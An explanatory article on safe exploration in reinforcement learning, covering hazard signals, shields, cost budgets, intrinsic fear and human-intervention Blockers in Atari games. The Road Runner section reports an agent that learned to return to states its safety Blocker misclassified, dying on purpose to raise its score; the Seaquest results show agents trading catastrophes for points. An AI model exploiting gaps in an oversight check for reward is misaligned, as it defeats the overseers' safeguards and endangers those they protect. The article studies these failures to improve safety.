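# Safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning using external hazard signals

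## Safe exploration and the signals that mark an action as hazardous

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying things and receiving numerical feedback on the results. Some of what it tries during training can do harm, such as when a robot arm hits someone or an industrial controller wrecks the machine it runs. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent gather the experience it needs without causing such harm. Many proposed solutions rely on a hazard signal, which is information from outside the agent that marks an action, or the state it leads to, as dangerous. The signal may come from a person watching the training, a safety interlock (a device that halts a machine when it crosses a limit), a written rule or another model.

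### How an agent learns

At each step, the agent observes the state s, a description of the current situation, and picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, a single number, and moves to a new state s′. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of drones that serve as flying base stations for a wireless network. The state includes each drone's position and battery level, an action may be to move or to recharge, and the reward goes up with service quality and down with energy use and collisions. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an end point, such as a crash or a time limit.

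The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. Discounting shrinks distant harm in the same way. With the same γ, a crash that carries a reward of −10 and happens 300 steps after the careless action that caused it counts as only about −0.5 when the agent chooses that action.

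The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the best policy's Q-values could pick the action with the highest value in every state, but it does not know them and has to estimate them. After each step, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, computes a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest current Q-value estimate in the new state. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards that target.

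For small problems, a table can hold one estimate for each state-action pair. A video game screen has far too many possible states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, typically the squared difference between its output and the target. Bista dates the public breakthrough to DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play many Atari games from raw pixels. When actions are continuous, like the torque on a joint, a second network usually outputs the action and the value network scores it. One update to a network shifts its estimates for many similar states at once. This reduces the experience needed for training, but estimates for rarely visited states, which often include dangerous ones, can be badly wrong.

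### Why exploration does harm

An agent must sometimes take an action to find out that it is good. The most common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, defines exploration as taking actions that seem less than ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. These actions can be dangerous because the agent does not yet understand what they will do. The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. It adds that more sophisticated exploration could be worse than random actions, because an agent that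 follows a coherent but bad plan for many steps can do more harm.

Suppose an agent with five possible actions takes 100,000 steps and acts at random on 10% of them (ε = 10%). It spends a tenth of its steps next to a hazard, where one of the five actions is dangerous. Of those 10,000 steps, about 1,000 are random, and about 200 of the random moves are dangerous. This count assumes that the learned policy is already perfect, so a tester who switched off the random moves would record no dangerous ones. Cutting ε to 1% reduces the count to about 20 but slows discovery. A real agent does worse, because it starts with an untrained network whose preferred action may itself be the dangerous one.

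Safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, not only the final one. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, call this the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. They apply the requirement to the policy that actually acts, including its random actions, and do not allow the trainer to meet it by stopping the run just before something goes wrong. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, with the same aim of making algorithms safe while they are still learning, so that an autonomous vehicle does not have to crash to learn how to avoid crashes.

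How strict the safety requirement is depends on the harm. A constraint violation is a single forbidden event or an excess over an allowed limit, and many systems can tolerate a low rate of violations. A catastrophe is a violation that is unacceptable even once, including on the first day of training. Neither matters much with a good enough simulator because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the agent can make its mistakes there, but they argue that such simulators are seldom available for robotics and driving. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that the difficulty of simulating human behaviour in particular would push training into the real world.

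Designers can program an agent by hand to avoid particular hazards. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed routine that takes over and gains altitude whenever the helicopter is too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they doubt that anyone could list every way an agent running a power grid could fail. A person could check risky actions instead, but the agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to keep up. It would therefore need to judge which actions to ask about, and it would need something safe to do while it waited for the answer.

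### What a hazard signal contains

Formally, a hazard signal is a function f(s, a) of the state and the action. The simplest kind is a flag, with f(s, a) = 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for any other. (Much of the literature has it the other way round, with 1 for safe.)

A good hazard signal has to account for more than the next step. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) show why in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, using a simplified gas turbine simulation. More fuel means more power, but it also feeds a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. They count any step with a reward below −1 as fatal. Fuel runs from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step, and above 0.5 the humming tends to grow. In a state with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 0.5, their equations give a reward of about 3.6, three times the best policy's average. Yet even if the agent cuts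 the fuel at every step from then on, the reward falls below −1 on the seventh step, and no other sequence of actions avoids this. They call such states supercritical, and they class an action as supercritical if it has any chance of leading to one.

Their own signal is graded. For each action, it estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took the action and then handed over to a backup policy meant to return the plant to familiar states. Comparing the estimate with −1 turns it into a binary flag, but this loses information. A graded signal also distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable margin and, for continuous actions, can indicate which way to adjust. A person watching a screen, however, can usually give little more than a yes or no.

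The timing of a hazard signal matters as much as its precision. A signal that arrives before the environment carries out the action can prevent the harm. One that arrives afterwards, such as a crash detector or a person pressing a "bad" button, can only improve later choices, so the agent commits a violation each time it learns from the signal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for an early signal. A "shield", which is a safety module computed from a formal specification and a coarse model of the environment, can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the agent's choice and correct it only if it is unsafe.

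Signals can also fail to flag a dangerous action (a missed hazard) or flag a safe one (a false alarm). Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with 200 dangerous moves and 99,800 safe ones, uses a signal that has a 5% error rate in both directions and blocks every action it flags. About 10 dangerous moves still get through, which is a large improvement for ordinary violations but inadequate when a single one could be catastrophic. The signal also blocks nearly 5,000 safe moves, so about 96 of every 100 alarms are false. These false alarms reduce sample efficiency, meaning the agent needs more steps of experience to reach a given performance. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) raises a related worry, that an inaccurate shield can discard the best action along with the bad ones.

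*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that accept false alarms to avoid missing any hazard. Its safety function approves an action only if every state the action could lead to is safe and has at least one approved action of its own. A model that deliberately overestimates what might happen determines which states are possible. By induction, an agent that starts in such a state and takes only approved actions stays safe until the end of the episode. This guarantee depends on the quality of the model, and the method cannot be used where no suitable model exists.

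### Where the signal enters the algorithm

A designer can connect a hazard signal to the learning process at six points:

- In the reward, the trainer subtracts a penalty whenever the agent takes a flagged action.
- In a constraint, the trainer keeps a separate tally of unsafe behaviour and looks for the best policy that stays under a limit.
- In the set of allowed actions, a filter removes the flagged ones before the agent chooses.
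- In the executed action, a module swaps a flagged choice for a safe one, as in the safety layer that Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, place after the policy.
- In the loss that trains the value network, an extra term pushes down the Q-values of flagged actions.
- In a separate predictor, a second network learns from past signals to estimate how dangerous a new state or action is.

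Only the filter and the swap block a flagged action. The reward, the constraint and the loss change which actions the agent tends to choose later. A predictor has no effect until the designer connects its output to one of these five points.

When a safety mechanism replaces the agent's proposed action with another, the trainer must decide which of the two to store with the resulting reward. Storing the proposed action teaches the agent that it was harmless. One remedy is to penalize the agent as well as replace its action. Krasowski and colleagues compared several ways of enforcing safe actions on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and all of them kept the agent safe throughout training. Replacing unsafe actions with safe ones performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty each time the safety function was triggered improved performance further.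 Both tasks are small control problems with a trustworthy model, so the ranking may not carry over to a signal that misses hazards.

### Constraints and cost budgets

The standard mathematical form for the constraint approach is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, given the action. The constrained version adds a cost, a number separate from the reward that the environment gives for unsafe behaviour at each step. Let R(π) be the expected return of policy π and C(π) its expected total cost per episode. The problem is then to

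maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget, the largest expected total cost per episode that a policy may incur.

Ray and colleagues argue for a cost budget over a fixed penalty. Nobody can calculate in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a budget, the designer specifies the acceptable cost d directly. The Lagrangian approach, a common solution method, then finds the penalty automatically. It maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), raising the multiplier λ while the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under.

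The budget d limits only the average cost per episode. With d = 1, a policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the next is within budget. Setting d = 0 rules that policy out, provided that costs are never negative, but an agent that does not yet know which actions carry a cost still has to find out. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not by itself provide a way to satisfy the constraint during exploration, and they propose scoring violations over the whole of training. They also address the objection that constraints only move the difficulty, because someone must still write a correct cost function. They reply that people can teach a cost function by example, just as they can a reward, and they conjecture that prohibitions should transfer well between tasks, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

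### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

Several of these ideas are older than deep learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorts the earlier work by whether it changes the objective or the exploration.

Methods that alter the objective replace the expected return with a more cautious criterion. One option is to judge each policy by its worst case. In an example that the survey borrows from Matthias Heger, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while another reliably returns 310 + 2γ. Maximising expected return selects the first policy by a single point, whereas the worst-case criterion selects the second. The constrained Markov decision process also alters the objective, but García and Fernández complain that its threshold is hard to choose and that it does not prevent fatal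 consequences in the short term. They make a similar complaint about methods that learn the probability of ending in an error state. To estimate that probability, the agent has to repeatedly visit error states, such as a crashed helicopter or a bankrupt company.

Methods that alter exploration keep the objective but change which actions the agent tries. Some use a risk measure that the agent computes from its own experience, which again comes too late to prevent the first mistakes. Others bring in outside knowledge through a starting policy, demonstrations, or advice from a teacher during training. García and Fernández consider initial knowledge insufficient because the agent later explores states that this knowledge does not cover. The teacher methods include a close precursor of the hazard signal, a yes-or-no function of state and action that determines at every step whether the agent takes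 its own action or the teacher's.

They argue that an agent needs outside knowledge because, if it explores at random, it must visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, so in a high-risk environment it cannot avoid every bad state by itself. Yang and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion using control theory. The argument shows that the agent needs outside knowledge to avoid the first catastrophe, but leaves open how much it can infer about later ones from a few labelled examples, and whether it can eventually do without the outside source.

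Hazard signals can fit either of the survey's two categories. A person's flag changes the objective if the trainer turns it into a penalty, and it changes the exploration if it blocks the action. Most of the surveyed methods were applied to problems much smaller than learning a video game from pixels. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that the risk-sensitive methods had not yet been tested with deep neural networks.

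## Intrinsic fear: a danger predictor trained on past catastrophes (2016)

Intrinsic fear is a method for deep Q-networks in which a detector signals a catastrophe only after it has happened. A second network learns from the steps that led to the catastrophe and warns the agent when it comes close to another. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) tested the method on two small control problems and three Atari games in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They released a first version of the paper in 2016, but the results below come from the final one. They use "catastrophe" for any state that a good policy should rarely or never enter, such as a fallen pole or a lost life. Their agents can go through hundreds of catastrophes, so the experiments measure how often these occur, not whether an agent can avoid the first one.

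### Why a trained agent repeats its mistakes

Lipton and colleagues argue that a large negative reward for a catastrophe deters an agent only while the agent keeps training on examples of that catastrophe. A deep Q-network trains on random batches from a replay buffer, which stores recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a cliff, it stops adding falls to the buffer, and new experience gradually replaces the old falls. Updates for other states still change the Q-values near the cliff, but no training examples remain to correct them. Eventually the Q-value of walking over the edge becomes high enough that the agent does it again, relearns to avoid the cliff, and repeats the cycle.

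Keeping all past experience only slows this down. Suppose an agent has fallen 100 times in 10 million steps. If the trainer samples evenly from all the steps in batches of 32, about one batch in 3,000 contains a fall. A table of Q-values doesn't have this problem, since changing one entry doesn't change the others.

The general phenomenon is called catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to how much the network forgets, not to any harm. Researchers had known about it since the 1980s. Lipton and colleagues treated it as a safety problem because a self-driving car with this flaw would have to hit a pedestrian occasionally to keep remembering to avoid them.

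Later measurements support the diagnosis. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned one kind of parking and then another. An algorithm with a replay buffer kept the old skill as long as enough old samples stayed in the buffer, while one without a buffer lost it after the switch. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a catastrophic move fluctuated between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. Forgetting may also be hard to remove without slowing learning. In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), Sanati, Lee and colleagues detected it in every deep learning setting they tried, including a deep Q-network on Cart-Pole, and in their regression experiments a moderate amount of it made learning faster.

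### The danger model and its labels

Intrinsic fear uses a separate network, the fear model F, to retain information about catastrophes that the Q-network may still forget. F takes a state s and outputs an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a catastrophe will follow within k steps, where k is called the fear radius. F has the same architecture as the Q-network except for the output layer.

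When a catastrophe happens, the trainer labels the states that led to it by putting the last k into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. With k = 5 and a catastrophe at step 100, the first 95 states count as safe and the next 5 as dangerous. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all its states count as dangerous. After every step, the trainer draws a batch, half from each buffer, and updates the fear model towards 1 for danger states and 0 for safe ones. The danger buffer keeps every state it receives, which is practical because catastrophes are infrequent. Danger states therefore still make up half of each batch long after the last catastrophe.

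The even split also inflates the output, an effect the paper does not discuss. Suppose 1% of the states in the two buffers are danger states, and catastrophe follows a particular state within k steps 1% of the time. A network trained on half-and-half batches would give that state a fear of 0.5, because the state turns up equally often in both halves. The output is thus better read as a ranking of states than as a probability, and it leans towards false alarms.

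### The altered target

Intrinsic fear takes the ordinary Q-learning target and subtracts a penalty for the danger of the next state s′:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. (The paper omits γ from this formula, though it includes γ in its ordinary target.) If s′ ends the episode, the target is r − λ. The pseudocode applies this target to every ending, so a task whose episodes can also end in success would need an exception.

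Adventure Seeker, a toy problem that Lipton and colleagues designed, shows the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. At each step it earns a reward equal to its position, but it falls off if it goes past either end. Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40. Suppose the player is at 0.96, γ is 0.99, and the network values the next state at 80 after a step right and at 79 after a step left. Suppose also that the fear model outputs 0.5 for the state after a step right and 0.1 for the state after a step left.

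| Action | Target without fear | Penalty | Target with fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 0.96 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.16 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 60.16 |
| Left | 0.96 + 0.99 × 79 = 79.17 | 40 × 0.1 = 4 | 75.17 |

Without the fear term, the agent learns to value the step towards the edge about one point more than backing away, but with the term it values backing away 15 points more.

The Q-network can still forget that the edge is dangerous, and the agent can then drift back towards it. But the penalty now starts several steps before the fall, so the agent can relearn from near misses. This works only if the fear radius is large enough for the agent to turn round in time.

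The trainer phases in the penalty by raising the fear factor linearly from 0 to λ over a chosen number of steps T, so the factor at step t is min(λ, λt/T). Lipton and colleagues found that this made training with large fear factors more stable. The penalty is therefore weakest at the start, when the agent knows least, though an untrained fear model would be of little use then anyway.

### Experiments

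All the networks had one hidden layer of 128 units. The main comparison was between a standard deep Q-network and the same network with intrinsic fear.

In Adventure Seeker, each move shifts the player by 0.01 plus random noise of about the same size. The solution is to move right when the player is below a certain height and left when above it. The standard network quickly found a policy close to this one, but as training continued it kept switching between that policy and always moving right. Over several training runs, every standard network ended up falling at a constant rate despite further training. Expected SARSA, a variant that learns the value of the policy it is following, also failed, so learning about one policy while following another does not explain the failures. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor that reached its full value of 40 after 1,000 moves, every intrinsic fear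 agent stopped falling within 14 episodes.

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 for each step that it succeeds. A catastrophe occurs when the pole falls to either side or the cart leaves either side of the screen. A standard network typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some intrinsic fear agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, and others failed. In the failed runs, the fear model's output exceeded 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. The successful runs often had outputs between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the Q-network a gradient between mild and imminent danger. Lipton and colleagues therefore widened the radius to 20. For that radius, they report only that intrinsic fear far outperformed the standard network. They also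 tried replaying failures more often, but this did not improve on the standard network.

For the Atari games, they labelled every lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Intrinsic fear earned more reward in all three games, but its effect on safety varied:

- In Asteroids, the agents had fewer catastrophes as well as more reward.
- In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, they had fewer catastrophes early on but later accepted more of them in exchange for points, and ended with a rate similar to the standard network's.
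- In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the standard network scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the intrinsic fear agents learned quickly.

The Freeway result mainly shows better sample efficiency. A chicken moving at random almost never reaches the far side to earn a point, but a penalty for approaching cars gives the agent something to learn from long before it first scores. The standard network did not use the lost-life labels, so some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from how intrinsic fear uses it.

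### Bounds on the lost return

Subtracting fear changes what the agent is optimising, so the best policy for the altered task may earn less in the original one. Lipton and colleagues bound this loss. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the original best policy π* is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. Let η(π) be the average reward per step of policy π in the original task, and let π̃ be the best policy for the task with fear. Then

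η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

This is because π* incurs a penalty of at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps in the altered task, so its score drops by at most λε. The best policy for the altered task must score at least as well as π* in that task, and removing the penalties can only raise that best policy's score.

With the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and an ε of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40 it could be 0.4, and once ε exceeds 2.5% the bound allows the agent to lose all its reward. The assumption about ε is less plausible in Adventure Seeker, because the reward rises all the way to the edge and an agent with a good policy stands as high as the noise allows. The bound also applies only to the policy at the end of successful training, so it doesn't limit the number of catastrophes during training.

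A further theorem covers errors in the fear model. Suppose the trainer picks the model with the fewest errors on N labelled states and uses a discount factor γ′ that may be lower than the true γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in return is at most of the order of

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′) · (V + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ′)/(1 − γ′),

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the fear model could fit. If γ′ = γ, the last term is zero and the loss vanishes as N grows. Lowering γ′ shrinks the effect of classification errors, but the price is steep: going from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the first term and adds 0.5 to the second, which is half the largest possible reward.

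The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. The proof has a constant of 3,200 in front of V/N. Adventure Seeker's fear model has about 400 weights, and if V is about that large, the bound with λ = 40 drops below the maximum reward only after about 50 million labelled states. The proof also requires those states to be a representative sample of the states the final policy visits, but half of each training batch consists of danger states, many of them collected under earlier policies.

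### The first catastrophes and the size of the penalty

The danger buffer starts empty, so the agent must experience catastrophes, probably several of each kind, before it can learn to fear them. One alternative is to supply examples in advance. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained a fear model on 38 short sequences of approaching a deadly state and 38 harmless ones before the agent started acting. They used a navigation task in which death ends the episode without any negative reward. Agents with this fear model survived for 108 to 135 steps on average, depending on how much resemblance to the examples was needed to trigger the penalty, compared with 115 for an agent without fear. However, they hardly ever completed the task, and none of the versions averaged more than 0.001 in reward, compared with 0.769 for an agent guided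 by a known good policy.

An older fear model in the same study compared single images and always produced at least a small penalty. Average survival fell to 61 steps because the agent lost less by dying than by continuing to take the penalty. Intrinsic fear applies the full penalty λ when an episode ends, which reduces the incentive to die but does not always remove it. With λ = 40 and γ = 0.99, an agent that expected a fear of 0.1 at every future step in Adventure Seeker would lose at least 300 by staying on the hill and only about 40 by falling off.

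A milder version of this problem is that the agent avoids safe, rewarding places. The reward in Adventure Seeker never exceeds 1 per step, so at λ = 40 a fear of 0.025 is enough to cancel it. Lipton and colleagues chose λ separately for different tasks and give no rule for setting it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers simpler penalties that apply only at the unsafe state, and shows how to find one large enough that the best policy takes only safe actions. For a task without randomness, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and an unsafe action leads to disaster within five steps, its argument gives a one-off penalty of just over 5.

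Randomness increases the penalty needed to keep an agent safe. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a threshold of (R_min − R_max) × D/C for the reward at an unsafe state, where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. C is 1 when nothing is random and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. In a small grid world with lava, penalties smaller than this threshold left the agent unsafe, and much larger ones slowed learning. Since D and C are hard to measure, the paper's algorithm estimates the threshold from the agent's value estimates. The method covers only unsafe states that end the episode.

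Other successors let the penalty vary. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds a cost that depends on how closely the current state resembles remembered unsafe states, and shrinks it when the agent's cost estimates are too high. Replacing this added cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered performance, and the agent violated its constraint more often with 5 than with 3. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a limit on average fear and adjusts the penalty's multiplier to meet it. All of these methods only discourage dangerous actions, so a random exploratory action can still cause a catastrophe, however large the penalty. Some later safety critics use a similar prediction to rule actions out.

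### Dependence on the detector

Intrinsic fear needs danger to build up over several steps. Lipton and colleagues say that it might fail where a single action, from any state, can cause a catastrophe with high probability, since there would be no lead-up to the catastrophe for the danger predictor to learn from.

They also assume that the agent can recognise a catastrophe once it has happened. A game reports a lost life without error, but a real detector might not be so reliable. If it misses a catastrophe and the episode continues, the labelling rule can put the preceding steps in the safe buffer, which trains the fear model to classify them as safe. A false alarm permanently adds k harmless states (20 in Cart-Pole) to the danger buffer. The theorem on classifier error assumes correct labels, so it does not cover these errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method,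 which they tested with noise-free costs from a simulator. For noisy costs, they suggest remembering a state as unsafe only if its expected total future cost passes a threshold, so that a single wrong reading matters less.

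## Human intervention in Atari games: a person who blocks dangerous moves (2017)

In human intervention reinforcement learning, a person sits between the agent and its environment and stops dangerous actions before they happen. A classifier called the Blocker learns from the person's decisions and then takes over. William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans proposed the method in *Trial without Error* and tested it on three Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn a task without causing any catastrophes, whereas intrinsic fear has to learn from catastrophes that have already happened. They succeeded in two games and fell short in the third, and calculated that more complex games would require an impractical amount of human labour.

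### Blocking an action

Saunders and colleagues let the human overseer decide which actions count as catastrophes. For example, a car that is learning to drive may be allowed to go too slowly but not to hit a pedestrian. Nobody has to write this down as a rule, as long as the overseer recognises the danger in time.

Each step of training then works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
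2. The person looks at both. If the action is acceptable, it goes ahead unchanged. If it is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action a* to the environment instead.
3. After a block, the person also replaces the reward with a penalty r*, so the agent learns that proposing a in state s was a bad choice.
4. The computer stores the state and the proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.

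The flag therefore affects both the executed action and the reward. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only what passes between the agent and the environment. It requires an environment slow enough for a person to react.

A person who steps in at the last moment can prevent only catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues call "locally avoidable", meaning that a correction just beforehand is enough. In Pong, a paddle about to enter a forbidden zone can turn back. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Hans and colleagues' gas turbine has the same problem. The Atari experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseers did not need to be good at the games.

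### The Blocker's threshold

The Blocker is a small convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. It takes the screen image and the proposed action and outputs a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions that more closely resemble those the person blocked. The Pong version has only two convolutional layers with four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units. For the other two games, Saunders and colleagues used a larger network, gave dangerous and safe examples equal total weight in training, and corrected wrong labels by hand.

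The Blocker stops any action that scores above a threshold. Missing a catastrophic action is more serious than blocking a safe one, so the threshold should be lower than 0.5, which would treat the two errors equally. Suppose the person has labelled 120 catastrophic actions, and the Blocker scores 118 of them above 0.5 and the other two at 0.3 and 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 would miss those two. A threshold of 0.05 would catch all 120, but it would also block every safe action that scores above 0.05. If that is 4% of 20,000 safe actions, the Blocker raises 800 false alarms, each of which overrides a harmless move and penalises the agent for it. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task.

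A threshold that catches every labelled catastrophe may still miss later ones. Even if a Blocker caught 120 out of 120 new examples, it could be missing up to about 2.5% of similar catastrophes, at 95% confidence. Later catastrophes may also look different, because the agent reaches new situations as it learns. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to oversee the agent again when this happens, though they did not do so in these experiments.

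### Three games with stipulated catastrophes

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so Saunders and colleagues chose an outcome in each game to count as one.

| Game | Learning algorithm | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | A3C | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing |
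| Road Runner | A3C | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent's next choice |

Double DQN is a variant of the deep Q-network. A3C trains a policy directly and samples actions from the probabilities it assigns. In Road Runner, the agent had to keep choosing until it proposed an action that the Blocker allowed. The Blocker never stopped the action with the lowest danger score, so that the agent always had a legal move.

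Saunders and Sastry themselves watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours and blocked catastrophic actions. They then paused the game to train the Blocker, and let it oversee the agent at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. Collecting examples of the agent shooting the other two barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours of labelling. The overseers avoided this by alternating between episodes that started on the left, in the centre and on the right.

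Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With human intervention and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at that rate the agent still dies about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it was not trained on: A3C agents with different designs, a Double DQN agent, and an agent that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. One period of human labelling can therefore protect several agents, at least when the hazard is as simple as the height of a paddle on the screen.

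### Blocking compared with a penalty

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could replace blocking. A person blocked catastrophes at the start, but afterwards the agent received only a penalty for each one. The penalty exceeded the best total score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so no later reward could make a catastrophe worthwhile. The test was weaker in Space Invaders, where the learning algorithm converted every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty could not outweigh the rest of an episode.

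The penalty-only agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. They also learned more slowly and scored lower than the agents with a Blocker, so blocking did not reduce performance.

There are two likely reasons why an agent would keep making moves it has learned to avoid. A3C picks actions at random, so it occasionally chooses one it rates as very unlikely to be good. The network may also forget the penalty, as the work on intrinsic fear says deep Q-networks do. To separate these causes, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent protected by the Blocker attempted a catastrophe. They switched off the random choice, the learning, or both.

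| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

When the agent kept learning but no longer chose any actions at random, its rate of attempted catastrophic actions rose more than sixfold, from 0.012 to 0.079. This may be because an agent that briefly comes to prefer a catastrophic action then takes it every time. When the agent stopped learning but still chose some actions at random, the rate was 0.003, and with both switched off it was 0. The difference between 0.012 and 0.003 is only about twice its standard error, but the difference between 0.079 and 0 is much clearer. Saunders and colleagues conclude that forgetting is the main cause of the attempts.

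An agent that still attempts 0.012 catastrophes per episode after mastering the game would cause about 120 in 10,000 episodes without a Blocker. Switching off the agent's learning would prevent most of these, but then it could not improve. The Blocker avoids this trade-off because it is a separate network that stays fixed while the agent continues to learn.

### Why the Road Runner Blocker failed

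In Road Runner, the agent can gain from a catastrophe, because dying at the right moment lets it repeat part of Level 1, where it scores more points than it would on Level 2. A first version of the Blocker kept deaths low for most of training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had reached situations that the Blocker misclassified, and it learned to return to them because dying there raised its score.

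Random exploration eventually produced a death that the Blocker failed to stop, and ordinary learning made the agent more likely to repeat it. The agent did not have to know anything about the Blocker. When missed hazards earn a reward, training will make them more common, so a low rate of misses on past data is little reassurance.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. But they knew the labels needed checking only because the agent had already died many times, and with real catastrophes that warning would have come too late.

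### The cost of human labels

*Trial without Error* gives a simple formula for the time C that a person must spend on labelling:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must review for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

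The factor ρ was so low because an untrained agent constantly tries to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid it and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the overseers had started with an agent that behaved this well, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of nonstop labelling.

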